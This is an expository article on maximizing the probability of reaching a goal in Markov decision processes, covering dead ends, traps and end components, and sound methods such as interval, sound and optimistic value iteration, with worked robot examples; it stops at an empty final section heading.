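# Maximizing the Probability of Reaching a Goal in Probabilistic Planning and Temporal-Logic Control

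## Goals, dead ends and the probability of success

Probabilistic planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose actions whose outcomes are uncertain. A planner takes a model of an environment and a goal, and returns a rule for choosing actions. Often no rule can guarantee reaching the goal, because a robot may break down or a budget may run out, so a natural objective is to make success as likely as possible. Planning researchers call this objective MAXPROB, and engineers who verify software and machines compute the same maximum probability under the name maximal reachability probability. Temporal-logic control extends the objective from reaching a state to following a pattern of behaviour, such as visiting two rooms in turn forever while avoiding a third. Learning agents can pursue the same objective when no model is available.

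### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every action in every state, a fixed probability of each next state. That probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. According to *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* by Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced the model in 1957 with the example of a factory machine that may break down or produce defective items, so someone must decide when to inspect it and when to repair it.

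A smaller example will do here. A delivery robot has four possible states: Start, Track, Base and Ditch. Base is the goal state, and by convention the robot stays there once it arrives. At Start it can choose between two actions:

- The shortcut leads to Base with probability 0.6, into the Ditch with probability 0.2 and back to Start with probability 0.2.
- The detour leads to Track for certain.

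At Track, the robot's only action is to drive on, which takes it to Base with probability 0.45, leaves it at Track with probability 0.5 and puts it in the Ditch with probability 0.05. The robot cannot leave the Ditch.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state or after each history. "Always take the shortcut" is a policy, and so is "try the shortcut once and, after sliding back to Start, take the detour", which requires remembering the slide. Once a policy is fixed, only chance remains in the MDP, so every run (sequence of states) has a definite probability. Under the detour policy, the run Start, Track, Track, Base has probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

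### Goal probability and dead ends

The goal probability of a policy is the chance that it ever reaches a goal state. "Ever" covers infinitely many moments, so the definition needs some care. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, split it up by the time of first arrival. For a policy π and a non-goal state s,

P^π(s) = Σ (t = 1, 2, 3, …) Pr[the run from s enters a goal state at step t and not before].

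A run can have only one first arrival, so no run is counted twice and the terms add up to the probability of reaching the goal. For the detour policy the terms are 0, then 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and so on, each half the one before, and they add up to 0.9. For the policy that always takes the shortcut they are 0.6, 0.12, 0.024 and so on, which add up to 0.75. Trying the shortcut once and then switching to the detour gives 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78.

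The optimal goal probability P*(s) is the highest goal probability that any policy achieves from s. In the example, P* is 0.9 at Start and Track, 1 at Base and 0 in the Ditch. A policy may use memory or choose actions at random, but neither is needed to achieve P*. Baier and colleagues note that in every finite MDP, some policy that fixes one action per state attains the maximum.

A dead end is a state, such as the Ditch, where P* is 0, so no policy can reach the goal from it. A state can also have goal probability 0 under one policy without being a dead end. If the robot could wait at Track, a policy of waiting there forever would never reach Base, but driving on would still reach it with probability 0.9. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes a dead end under one policy from a dead end under every policy. Here the term always has the second meaning.

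A proper policy reaches the goal with probability 1, which is slightly weaker than requiring every run to succeed. Suppose the track were safer, so that driving on led to Base half the time and left the robot at Track the other half. A run could still stay at Track forever, but with probability 0, so the detour policy would be proper. (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, also count a policy as proper if its runs are sure to end somewhere, even in failure.) In the robot's actual MDP, no policy is proper from Start, because each one risks the Ditch.

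Such unavoidable dead ends are common. Steinmetz and colleagues point to tasks where actions can fail until the agent runs out of options, and to tasks where every action uses up some of a limited budget, such as money or fuel, and the agent fails if it runs out before reaching the goal. One of their test cases is simulated penetration testing, where an attacker can try each exploit on a network at most once because a second try would give the same result. The goal probability then measures how exposed the network is.

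Kolobov and colleagues interpret 1 − P*(s) as the smallest possible chance of reaching a dead end from s. This holds only if the agent cannot stall. For example, a robot that could wait safely at Start forever would avoid the Ditch without ever reaching Base.

### Why expected cost stops ranking policies

Most work on reaching goals under uncertainty uses a different objective, least expected cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, gave this problem its present name, the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), while admitting that it already had three others. In its standard form an SSP rests on two assumptions:

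1. A proper policy exists.
2. Every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

The second assumption is hard to check directly, so most solvers require every action outside the goal to have a positive cost, as Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011) explain in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*. An agent that never reaches the goal then accumulates cost without limit.

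Under the two assumptions, some policy has a finite expected cost, and any policy that risks never reaching the goal has an infinite one. The policy with the lowest expected cost is therefore always proper, so the problem needs no separate requirement to reach the goal. If the second assumption fails, *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) shows that an improper policy may be optimal, for instance because staying in a zero-cost loop costs less than travelling to the goal.

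Unavoidable dead ends violate the first assumption. Suppose every step costs the robot 1, including each step it spends stuck in the Ditch. Any positive probability of ending there makes a policy's expected cost infinite. The detour policy ends in the Ditch with probability 0.1 and the shortcut policy with probability 0.25, so both have infinite expected cost, as would a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Expected cost therefore can't be used to compare policies, because it is infinite for all of them.

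It doesn't help to stop adding cost when the robot enters the Ditch, because without a penalty for failure, minimizing cost favors failing quickly. The detour policy would then cost 3 on average and the shortcut policy 1.25, so the worse policy would rank higher. If the robot could also drive straight into the Ditch, that policy would cost only 1 and rank highest.

Kolobov and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, and the climbers assign death an infinite penalty, so every plan has infinite expected cost. The natural first aim is then to maximize the probability of reaching the summit without a fatal accident. When the penalty for failure is finite, a planner can include it and still minimize expected cost.

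### The MAXPROB objective

MAXPROB is the objective of maximizing the probability of reaching the goal, ignoring cost. A policy is optimal from s if its goal probability equals P*(s). For the robot, the optimal policy is to take the detour, however long it is, because it reaches the goal with probability 0.9.

The objective can also be written as an ordinary reward problem. In the 2011 paper, Kolobov and colleagues set every action's reward to 0 and give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They add a final state after the goal, where nothing more happens, so that the agent collects this reward only once. The total reward of a run is then 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected total reward equals its goal probability. The 2024 paper on failure probability uses the equivalent formulation with costs, −1 for reaching the goal and 0 elsewhere, to find a problem's dead ends.

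For this to work, the reward must be undiscounted, so that a success after a thousand moves counts as much as a success after one. A discount factor is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.8 per move, the shortcut policy is worth about 0.57 and the detour policy 0.48, so a discounting agent would prefer the shortcut, even though it fails more often, because its successes come sooner.

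Ignoring cost can make a model easier to build. The 2011 paper gives the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. The costs of inserting control rods or adjusting the coolant are hard to estimate, and the penalty for a failed shutdown is harder still. An engineer who maximizes the probability of a safe shutdown needs none of these numbers. But when actions have no cost, an agent can raise and lower the control rods forever without penalty. Such loops, called traps, can cause the algorithms that compute P* to give wrong answers.

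### Model checkers and planning competitions

Two research communities arrived at this objective separately. The first works on probabilistic model checking, the automatic verification of systems that involve chance, where the maximum probability often describes a worst case. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of requiring that the maximum probability of an airbag failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds be at most one in a million. The "goal state" here is the failure, and the maximum is taken over all the choices the model leaves open. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis did the founding work in the early 1990s. Their *Markov decision processes and regular events* (1998) studies optimal policies for properties of infinite runs, a much wider class of objectives than reaching a state.

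The second community builds automatic planners, and its competitions used success rates to measure planner quality. The International Planning Competition added a probabilistic track in 2004. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) explains that a plain goal in the track's input language meant "maximize the probability of achieving this". The organizers ran each planner 30 times on each problem and, on problems without action costs, scored it by the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

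Exploding Blocksworld, one of these problems, shows how a plan can maximize its probability of success. The planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Each time it puts down an undetonated block, the block detonates with probability 0.3 and destroys whatever is beneath it. The textbook method of first unstacking everything onto the table has a 92% chance of destroying the table after seven blocks. The best plan for the competition's problem repeatedly picks up one block and puts it down on a block that the final arrangement does not need, until the first block detonates and is safe to use. It then does the same with others. The problem does not penalize extra actions, so the repetition does no harm. Two risky moves remain, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and Younes and colleagues state that no plan does better.

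The 2008 competition judged its Exploding Blocksworld entries in the same way, by success over 100 runs per problem. The 2011 paper pointed out that the organizers were in effect scoring planners by goal probability, and named this criterion MAXPROB. Steinmetz and colleagues observe that the match was not exact, because a time limit also favours policies that finish quickly. In *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning*, Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues (2020) found that the model-checking and planning communities had for years developed methods for the same problem largely independently, with little contact. They wrote translators so that each community could run the other's test problems.

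### Three plans

In Exploding Blocksworld the best plan fails half the time, and few people would object to an agent that works hard to improve on that. The objective is easier to question when success is nearly certain. For example, an MDP could have one starting state and three actions, each of which leads in a single step either to the goal or to a dead end.

| Plan | Cost | Goal probability | Expected failures in 10,000 attempts |
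|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Careful | 100 | 0.999 | 10 |
| Exhaustive | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 1 |

P* at the starting state is 0.9999, and only the exhaustive plan attains it, so a MAXPROB agent picks that plan. It would do so even if the plan's cost were ten billion, because the calculation does not include cost. The size of the advantage does not matter either, so the agent would choose a plan with goal probability 0.99991 over the exhaustive one, whatever its cost. The agent would be indifferent only if two plans had exactly the same goal probability, and then it might choose the one with the higher cost.

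Choosing the exhaustive plan over the careful one prevents about nine failures in 10,000 attempts but adds 9,900 to the cost of every attempt. Whether that is sensible depends on the consequences of a failure, which MAXPROB does not take into account.

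## Why waiting forever can look optimal

Each of the three plans takes a single step, so P* is just the largest of three numbers. In a larger model a planner has to compute it. Most methods start from an equation that ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can come next:

V(s) = 1 if s is a goal state, and otherwise

V(s) = max (over actions a) Σ (over next states s′) P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

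This is the optimality equation, or Bellman equation, for goal probability. P* satisfies it because an agent does best from s by choosing the best first action and then acting as well as possible from wherever it lands. Other functions satisfy it too. For example, the function that gives every state the value 1 does, because any average of ones is 1.

The delivery robot shows one source of the ambiguity. The robot can't leave the Ditch, so the equation for that state is V(Ditch) = V(Ditch), which holds for any number d. The remaining equations then give Start and Track the value 0.9 + 0.1d. This is correct when d = 0, but when d = 1 the robot appears certain to succeed. We can remove this ambiguity by finding the dead ends beforehand, with a graph search explained at the end of this section, and fixing their values at 0.

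Setting the value of dead ends to 0 is enough when the policy is already fixed, but not when the agent has choices. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) covers Markov chains, which are models without choices. It proves that if every state that cannot succeed has value 0 and every state that is certain to succeed has value 1, the equations for the remaining states have exactly one solution.

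### Wait or go

Take a state x with two actions. Waiting leaves the agent in x. Going leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a dead end with probability 0.1. With the goal fixed at 1 and the dead end at 0, the equation for x is

V(x) = max(V(x), 0.9).

Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves the equation. The correct value is 0.9, because the agent can succeed only by eventually going, and going succeeds with probability 0.9.

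Value iteration, the standard way to solve such equations, starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of its equation. If the guess for x is 0, the first sweep raises it to 0.9 and later sweeps leave it there. If the guess is 0.95 or 1, it never changes. Starting at 1 is a natural way to get an upper bound on the probability of success, but here that bound stays at 1.

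The wrong value also leads to the wrong action. A greedy agent picks the action that looks best according to the current values of the successor states. When V(x) = 1, waiting looks worth 1 and going only 0.9, so the agent waits. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it waits forever and reaches the goal with probability 0.

Even with the correct value, V(x) = 0.9, waiting and going are both worth 0.9, so an agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never succeeds. The tie itself is correct, because under MAXPROB an agent can wait any finite number of steps, then go, and still succeed with probability 0.9. Only waiting forever reduces that probability to 0. The equation compares actions one step at a time, so it assigns waiting the same value whether the agent eventually goes or waits forever.

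A cycle can also keep the lower and upper bounds from meeting at states outside it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent can cycle between two states. The bounds on the values of these two states start at 0 and 1 and never change. The initial state is outside the cycle, but its bounds depend on theirs and settle at 0.5 and 1.

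### Why starting from 0 works

After n sweeps, value iteration has computed the best average score in a game that stops after n moves. An agent scores 1 if it has reached the goal, 0 if it is in a dead end, and otherwise the initial guess for its current state.

A guess of 0 therefore counts unfinished runs as failures, so V after n sweeps is the best chance of reaching the goal within n moves. For the robot at Start, this is 0.6 for one move, 0.72 for two and 0.744 for three, each time by taking the shortcut. With four moves the detour is better, at 0.7875. As the number of moves increases further, the values rise towards 0.9.

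Value iteration from 0 converges to P*, even when there are traps. After n iterations, it gives the highest probability of reaching the goal within n moves, which can't exceed P*. It is also at least an optimal policy's probability of reaching the goal within n moves, which approaches P* as n grows. P* is also the smallest solution of the Bellman equation once dead ends are set to 0, which is why *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) and *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) both define the maximum probability as a least fixed point.

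An initial guess of 1 counts unfinished runs as successes. This is harmless in the robot's model once the Ditch's value is set to 0. The value of Track falls from 1 to 0.95, 0.925 and 0.9125, approaching 0.9, because runs soon end at Base or in the Ditch and the score for unfinished runs stops mattering. In state x, a run in which the agent keeps waiting is still unfinished after any number of moves, so the agent scores 1 without taking the risk of going.

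Waiting forever can look optimal because moves in MAXPROB cost nothing and rewards are undiscounted. If every step cost 1 and the agent minimized its total cost J, waiting would cost 1 + J(x), which is more than J(x) for any finite J, so waiting would never look optimal. With a discount factor of 0.8, the equation would be V(x) = max(0.8 · V(x), 0.72), whose only solution is 0.72. But either change would alter the objective, as the discounted robot's preference for the shortcut showed. The repairs below keep the objective and change how the planner treats the cycles.

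Starting from 0 avoids wrong limits, but it leaves ties between waiting and going and does not show how far the current values are from P*. Deciding when to stop requires an upper bound that also converges, as the next section explains.

### End components and traps

The state x with the action "wait" is the smallest example of an end component. An end component is a set of states, with one or more actions chosen for each, that has two properties:

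- None of the chosen actions can lead out of the set, even by bad luck.
- By using only the chosen actions, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other.

An agent inside an end component can therefore stay there indefinitely. Palasamudram and colleagues call the chosen actions staying actions and the other actions available in those states exit actions. At x, "wait" is a staying action and "go" is an exit action. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. A trap is an end component without a goal state. The Ditch is a trap with no exit, while x is a trap that the agent can leave at any time.

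A cycle in the model is not necessarily an end component. The shortcut returns the robot to Start with probability 0.2 but can also take it to Base or into the Ditch, so the robot cannot keep taking the shortcut forever.

End components matter because they are the only places where a run can end up. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) states this as a lemma and credits it to Luca de Alfaro's 1999 work. Under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often, with the actions the agent takes there infinitely often, form an end component with probability 1. This is because if an agent takes an action infinitely often, every outcome with positive probability almost surely happens infinitely often too. The agent therefore can't stay forever in a set if the actions it keeps taking there might lead out of it.

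A run that misses the goal therefore almost surely ends in a trap. If the only end components are the goal and the dead end, every policy almost surely reaches one of them, so runs that never finish have probability zero and the equation has only one solution. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof that the lower and upper bounds converge to the same values in such models. The task is then to convert any other model to this form.

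To do that, a planner first has to find the maximal end components. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis gave a procedure for a closely related task, finding an end component that contains a particular kind of state. Adapted to find all the maximal ones, it repeats these steps until nothing changes:

1. Group the states so that two states share a group if each can be reached from the other by the remaining actions.
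2. Delete every action that has any chance of leading out of its group.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.

The parts of the model that remain are its maximal end components. On the robot's model, the procedure deletes the actions of taking the shortcut, taking the detour and driving on, then the states Start and Track, leaving only Base and the Ditch. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the model, and there are at most as many passes as states. *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition* describes this decomposition as a prerequisite for sound probabilistic model checking and gives the first computer-checked proof that an algorithm for it is correct.

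### Collapsing a trap

Suppose a robot can drive back and forth between two loading bays, A and B. Driving from A to B always works. Driving from B to A works half the time and otherwise leaves the robot at B. Bay A has a ramp that leads to the goal with probability 0.9, and bay B has a lift that leads there with probability 0.7. If either fails, the robot is in a dead end. The equations are

V(A) = max(V(B), 0.9) and V(B) = max(0.5 · V(A) + 0.5 · V(B), 0.7).

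Any value from 0.9 to 1 solves the equations if both bays share it, just as with x. The two bays form a trap, where the drives between them are the staying actions and the ramp and the lift are the exits.

P* is the same at both bays, because a robot at one can almost surely get to the other without losing anything. This is true of the states in any end component, and so a planner can merge them:

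1. Replace the trap with a single new state.
2. Redirect every transition that led to a state in the trap to the new state.
3. Give the new state all the exit actions of the trap and none of its staying actions.

If a trap has no exits, it is a dead end with value 0. For the bays, the new state has two actions, the ramp and the lift, so the equation is V = max(0.9, 0.7), and its only solution is 0.9. An exit action may sometimes lead back into the trap. This is not a problem, because the action also has some chance of leading out, so the agent cannot stay forever by repeating it.

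The merged model has the same maximum goal probability as the original, as *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes, because merging removes only the option of circling, which never brings the agent closer to the goal. Value iteration on the merged model converges to P* from any starting values between 0 and 1.

The planner still has to convert the solution into a policy for the original model, where the robot cannot take the ramp from bay B. Palasamudram and colleagues label each action of a merged state with the original state it belongs to, so the label on the chosen exit gives its location. The robot goes to bay A and takes the ramp there. In general, the agent takes the chosen exit when it is at the state with that exit. At every other state in the trap, it takes a staying action that has some chance of bringing it a step closer to the exit. A search backwards from the exit finds these actions.

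Courcoubetis and Yannakakis used a policy of this kind, with a tree of moves that all point towards one chosen state, and explained why it succeeds. If the trap has n states, then from any of them there is a positive probability that the next n moves all go the right way, which is enough to reach the chosen state. A failed attempt leaves the agent inside the trap, where it can try again as many times as it needs, so it arrives almost surely. Here the robot at B may need several drives to get to A, but the probability that it never gets there is 0.

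It's important to choose a single exit for the whole trap. Suppose the lift and the ramp both gave a 0.9 probability of reaching the goal. A robot that headed for the lift whenever it was at A and for the ramp whenever it was at B would always be heading for an optimal exit, but it would drive between the bays forever.

### Deflating the upper bound

A planner can also correct the upper bounds directly, without changing the model, which is known as deflation. An agent in a trap must take some exit action before it can reach the goal, so its chance of success is at most the value of the best exit. After each ordinary sweep, the planner lowers the upper bound of every state in the trap to the value of the best exit, computed from the current upper bounds of the states that exit leads to.

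At x, the upper bound drops from 1 to 0.9 at once. At the two bays, the best exit is the ramp, so both upper bounds drop to 0.9. In a longer problem, the exits may lead to states whose upper bounds are still too high, so the planner has to deflate again as those bounds come down.

The cap must come from the best exit of the whole trap. If the planner capped bay B by its own exit, the lift, the cap would be 0.7. The true value is 0.9 because the robot can drive to the ramp, so 0.7 would not be an upper bound.

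Deflation sets every state in a maximal trap to the value of the trap's best exit. This is the same calculation as updating the merged state in the collapsed model, so both methods converge to the same answer. Collapsing happens once, before the main computation, but it requires rebuilding the model and translating the policy back afterwards. Deflation keeps the original states but has to be repeated. It suits planners that build the model piece by piece, because they can deflate the traps they have found so far and treat every unexplored action as an exit with upper bound 1. Deflation also leaves ties between actions. When both bays have the correct value of 0.9, driving away from A is worth as much as taking the ramp, so the planner still has to choose an exit and direct the robot towards it.

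Kolobov and colleagues look for traps only after ordinary updates stop changing the values. They then build the graph of all actions that are greedy for those values. If the graph contains a trap that is inflating the values, they eliminate it, which changes the values, and resume updating. In the wait-or-go case with a starting value of 1, waiting is the only greedy action at x, so the trap shows up immediately. They state that the method converges to P* from any starting values. FRET, their search method for large problems, applies the same idea without visiting every state.

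### Finding certain failure and certain success

A planner needs to know only which outcomes of each action are possible, not their probabilities, to identify the states where P* is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

To find the states where the probability of reaching the goal is 0, it searches backwards from the goal. It marks the goal states, then repeatedly marks any state with an action that might lead to a marked state, until it can mark nothing more. Some policy has a positive chance of reaching the goal from each marked state. The unmarked states are the dead ends, because every action there leads only to other unmarked states, so no policy can reach the goal.

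Probability 1 takes more work, because it isn't enough for success to be possible. The planner starts with all states that are not dead ends as candidates and then repeats two steps:

1. Allow only actions whose every possible outcome is a candidate.
2. Search backwards from the goal using only the allowed actions, and drop every candidate that the search does not reach.

Dropping a candidate may rule out further actions, so the planner continues until no more candidates drop out. The remaining states are exactly those with P* = 1. From each, the agent can keep to allowed actions, so it never risks a dead end, and it always has some chance of getting closer to the goal. It can try again after every failure, so it succeeds almost surely, as in the argument about reaching an exit.

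In the robot's model, both the shortcut and driving on might end in the Ditch, so neither is allowed. The detour is allowed, but the robot has no allowed way onward from Track, so the planner drops both Start and Track, and only Base remains. With the safer track, driving on cannot end in the Ditch, so all three states remain, and they would remain even if driving on worked only once in a thousand tries. The result depends only on which probabilities are exactly zero, so if driving on had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in the Ditch, the planner would drop Start and Track again, even though their success probability would still be about 0.999999998.

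These searches involve no rounding and reduce the number of states that need numerical work. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* uses this kind of preprocessing, which considers only the graph's structure. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that efficient graph algorithms can find the states with probability 1 even for much richer specifications, and that the remaining problem is then to maximize the probability of reaching one of those states.

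Even where success is certain, the values alone don't determine which actions achieve it. Suppose that going from x always led to the goal. The equation would be V(x) = max(V(x), 1), and even value iteration from 1 would give the right answer. But waiting and going would both have value 1, so an agent could wait at x forever. The backward search avoids this if the planner records, for each state, the action by which the search reached it in its last round. That action always has some chance of taking the agent a step closer to the goal, so an agent that follows the recorded actions almost surely reaches it.

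## Computing the maximum probability with a guaranteed error

The graph searches find the states where P* is exactly 0 or 1. For every other state, value iteration starting from 0 only approaches P*, so the planner has to decide when to stop. *Sound Value Iteration* points out that standard value iteration does not show how much error remains. For years, implementations nevertheless stopped when a sweep changed no value by more than a small threshold.

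### Why a small change can hide a large error

Suppose an agent is in a state with a single action, "try", which leaves it where it is with probability 0.998 and takes it to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.001 each. The agent almost surely ends up in the goal or the dead end, with equal chances, so the true maximum probability of reaching the goal is 0.5.

Value iteration from 0 gives this state the value 0.5 · (1 − 0.998ⁿ) after n sweeps, and sweep n changes the value by 0.001 · 0.998ⁿ⁻¹. With a threshold of 0.0001, the rule stops after 1,152 sweeps and returns 0.4502. The remaining error, 0.5 · 0.998ⁿ, is 499 times the last change, and this ratio is the same after every sweep. Each later sweep would add 99.8% as much as the one before, and these additions would add up to the missing 0.05.

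A smaller threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio depends on the model. If the agent stayed put with probability 0.99998 and split the rest evenly, the first sweep would change the value by only 0.00001, so the rule would stop there and return 0.00001 instead of 0.5.

Discounted problems don't have this difficulty. With a discount factor of 0.8, the error in any model is at most four times the change in the last iteration, so a planner can choose a safe stopping threshold in advance. Goal probability has no discount factor, so no such multiplier works for every model.

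Stopping the computation early can also miss the best policy. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues) describes a model with two corridors of length n, one ending in success and the other in failure. The agent enters each corridor with probability 1/2. "Move" takes it one step further with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it back to the start. "Jump" ends the run immediately, with equal chances of success and failure.

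Jumping everywhere succeeds with probability 1/2. The agent does better by moving everywhere except just before the end of the bad corridor, where it jumps. It then succeeds with probability 2/3, because it can retry as often as it likes and an attempt that ends is twice as likely to end well as badly. With n = 20, only about one attempt in 350,000 ends at all, so the computed values reflect the advantage of moving very slowly. Storm and mcsta, two probabilistic model checkers, both returned 0.500 under the usual stopping rule.

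### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege proposed a direct remedy, interval iteration, which runs value iteration from both sides at once. The planner needs the full model, the goal states and a tolerance ε. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the value of goal states at 1 and of dead ends at 0, and collapse every other trap into a single state.
2. Give every remaining state a lower value L = 0 and an upper value U = 1.
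3. In each sweep, recompute all the L values from the current L values and all the U values from the current U values, using the Bellman equation.
4. Stop when the gap U − L at the starting state is at most ε.

Counting unfinished runs as failures gives L and counting them as successes gives U, so P* lies between the two after every sweep. For the "try" state, the bounds after n sweeps are 0.5 ± 0.5 · 0.998ⁿ. When the usual rule stops, after 1,152 sweeps, they are still 0.450 and 0.550, and this gap shows that the computation hasn't finished. The gap falls below 0.000001 after 6,901 sweeps. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* uses a relative stopping rule, which compares the gap with the size of the value, and gives 0.001 and 0.000001 as common choices of ε.

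Collapsing the traps guarantees that the gap closes. Suppose k undecided states remain and the smallest nonzero probability in the model is p. Without traps, every policy has at least a pᵏ chance of finishing within k moves, so each block of k sweeps multiplies the largest gap by at most 1 − pᵏ. That factor can be extremely close to 1, but *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* reports that convergence on most instances is much faster than theory suggests.

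Baier, Klein and colleagues extended the method to expected costs in 2017. Unlike a probability, which is at most 1, an expected cost has no fixed upper limit, so the planner first has to compute a valid upper bound to start from.

### Letting simulation choose what to update

Interval iteration updates every state in every sweep, including states that a good policy would hardly ever visit. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) kept the two bounds but used simulated runs to decide where to update them. The planner needs a starting state, a tolerance and a way to generate a state's actions and transition probabilities on demand. Unvisited states keep the bounds 0 and 1. The planner repeats these steps:

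1. Simulate a run from the starting state, always taking the action with the highest upper value and drawing the next state at random.
2. When the run reaches the goal or a dead end, go back along it and recompute both bounds at each state it visited.
3. If runs keep circling, look for traps among the states explored so far, and collapse or deflate them.
4. Stop when the gap at the starting state is at most ε.

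The planner simulates random runs, but it computes the bounds from the model's exact probabilities instead of estimating them from the runs. The bounds are therefore valid whichever runs occur, and the randomness affects only how long the computation takes.

In the delivery robot example, the shortcut's upper value is at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, while the detour's upper value never drops below 0.9, so every simulated run takes the detour. Each update at Track halves the gap between its bounds, so twenty updates bring the gap below 0.000001. If the shortcut's remaining 0.2 chance led to a large unexplored district instead of back to Start, the shortcut would still be worth at most 0.8, and the planner would never need to explore the district.

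How much this saves depends on the model. Some models have a small "core", a set of states that runs leave with probability at most ε under every policy, and a planner can ignore everything outside it. Hartmanns and colleagues did not test partial exploration in their experiments, noting that earlier comparisons had found it faster on some models and slower on others.

### Sound value iteration

Interval iteration is slow on the "try" state because it starts from an upper value of 1 and lowers it a little at a time. Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, instead derives its upper bound from the lower-bound computation. It takes the same inputs as interval iteration and also requires a model without traps.

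After k sweeps the planner has two numbers for each undecided state s. The first, x(s), is the probability of reaching the goal within k moves, and y(s) is the probability that the run is still unfinished. If the values of all undecided states lie between l and u, then the value of s lies between

x(s) + y(s) · l and x(s) + y(s) · u.

The bound u comes from the undecided state with the highest value, v. An unfinished run from that state is in some undecided state, whose value is at most v. So v ≤ x + y · v, which rearranges to v ≤ x / (1 − y). Because this state is unknown, the planner computes x / (1 − y) for every undecided state and takes the largest result as u. By the same argument, the smallest result is a valid l. These formulas work once y is below 1 at every undecided state. The planner stops when the interval at the starting state, which has width y · (u − l), is narrow enough.

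After one sweep, the "try" state has x = 0.001 and y = 0.998, so l and u are both 0.001 / 0.002 = 0.5. The method finishes in one sweep because all unfinished runs are in the same state. It helps less when undecided states have very different values, because l and u then stay apart and y itself has to become small.

If the agent has choices, the best action can depend on u, since a higher u makes prolonging the run more attractive. The planner chooses the best actions for the current u. It also records how far u could fall before one of those choices would have been wrong, and it doesn't lower u past that point.

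### Optimistic value iteration

Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration (2020) first guesses an upper bound and then checks it. The planner does the following:

1. Run ordinary value iteration from 0 until the changes are small. Call the result v.
2. Guess an upper bound by adding ε to v at every undecided state. Call the guess u.
3. Apply one sweep to u. If no state's value rises, accept u and stop.
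4. If some values rise and others fall, continue updating u for a limited number of sweeps and repeat the check.
5. If the guess turns out to be too low, discard it and return to step 1 with a smaller threshold.

The check works because applying a sweep to two sets of values preserves any ordering between them. If one sweep raises none of the values in u, no later sweep will either. Value iteration from 0 starts no higher than u, so its values never exceed u, and neither does their limit, P*.

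For the "try" state, the first guess is 0.4502 plus 0.000001. A sweep raises it by about 0.0001, so the planner rejects it. The check can't succeed until v is within 0.000001 of 0.5, which takes 6,555 sweeps. That is only slightly fewer sweeps than interval iteration needs, but most of them update one set of values instead of two.

An accepted guess is a true upper bound even in a model with traps. But the method may never find an acceptable guess in such a model. Hartmanns and colleagues found several models on which it finished only after they collapsed the traps.

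### Linear programming and policy iteration

Two older methods give exact answers in theory. Linear programming minimizes a sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. For goal probability, the program is:

minimize Σ V(s) over all states s, subject to

- V(s) = 1 for every goal state, and V(s) ≥ 0 for every other state;
- V(s) ≥ Σ (over next states s′) P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every non-goal state s and every action a.

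The linear program's inequalities require that a sweep raise no value, as does the check in optimistic value iteration, so every solution is an upper bound on P*. P* also satisfies the inequalities, so it is the smallest solution, and minimizing finds it. Traps cause no error. In the wait-or-go example, the inequalities are V(x) ≥ V(x) and V(x) ≥ 0.9, and the smallest solution is 0.9. Linear programs have polynomial-time algorithms, while value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time in the worst case.

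Policy iteration starts with any policy that fixes one action per state. It computes the policy's goal probabilities by solving a system of linear equations, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing improves. Each new policy is better than the one before, and there are finitely many such policies, so the process ends with an optimal one.

Both guarantees depend on exact calculation. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that solving each policy's equations to within ε does not guarantee a final answer within ε. In their example, action a reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails. Action b leads to a state where the run ends with a tiny probability δ, succeeding or failing with equal chance, and otherwise the agent returns to choose again. Choosing b every time succeeds with probability 0.5.

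Suppose policy iteration starts with a. Taking b once and then a improves the chance of success by only 0.4 · δ. If δ is 0.000001, the improvement is 0.0000004, so a solver with an error of 0.000001 can miss it. If it does, policy iteration stops at a success probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The algorithm evaluates the gain from taking b only once, but the agent could take b at every return and add to that gain each time.

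An exact solver avoids this by storing every number as a fraction of two integers. The integers can grow very long, which slows each step.

### How the methods compare in practice

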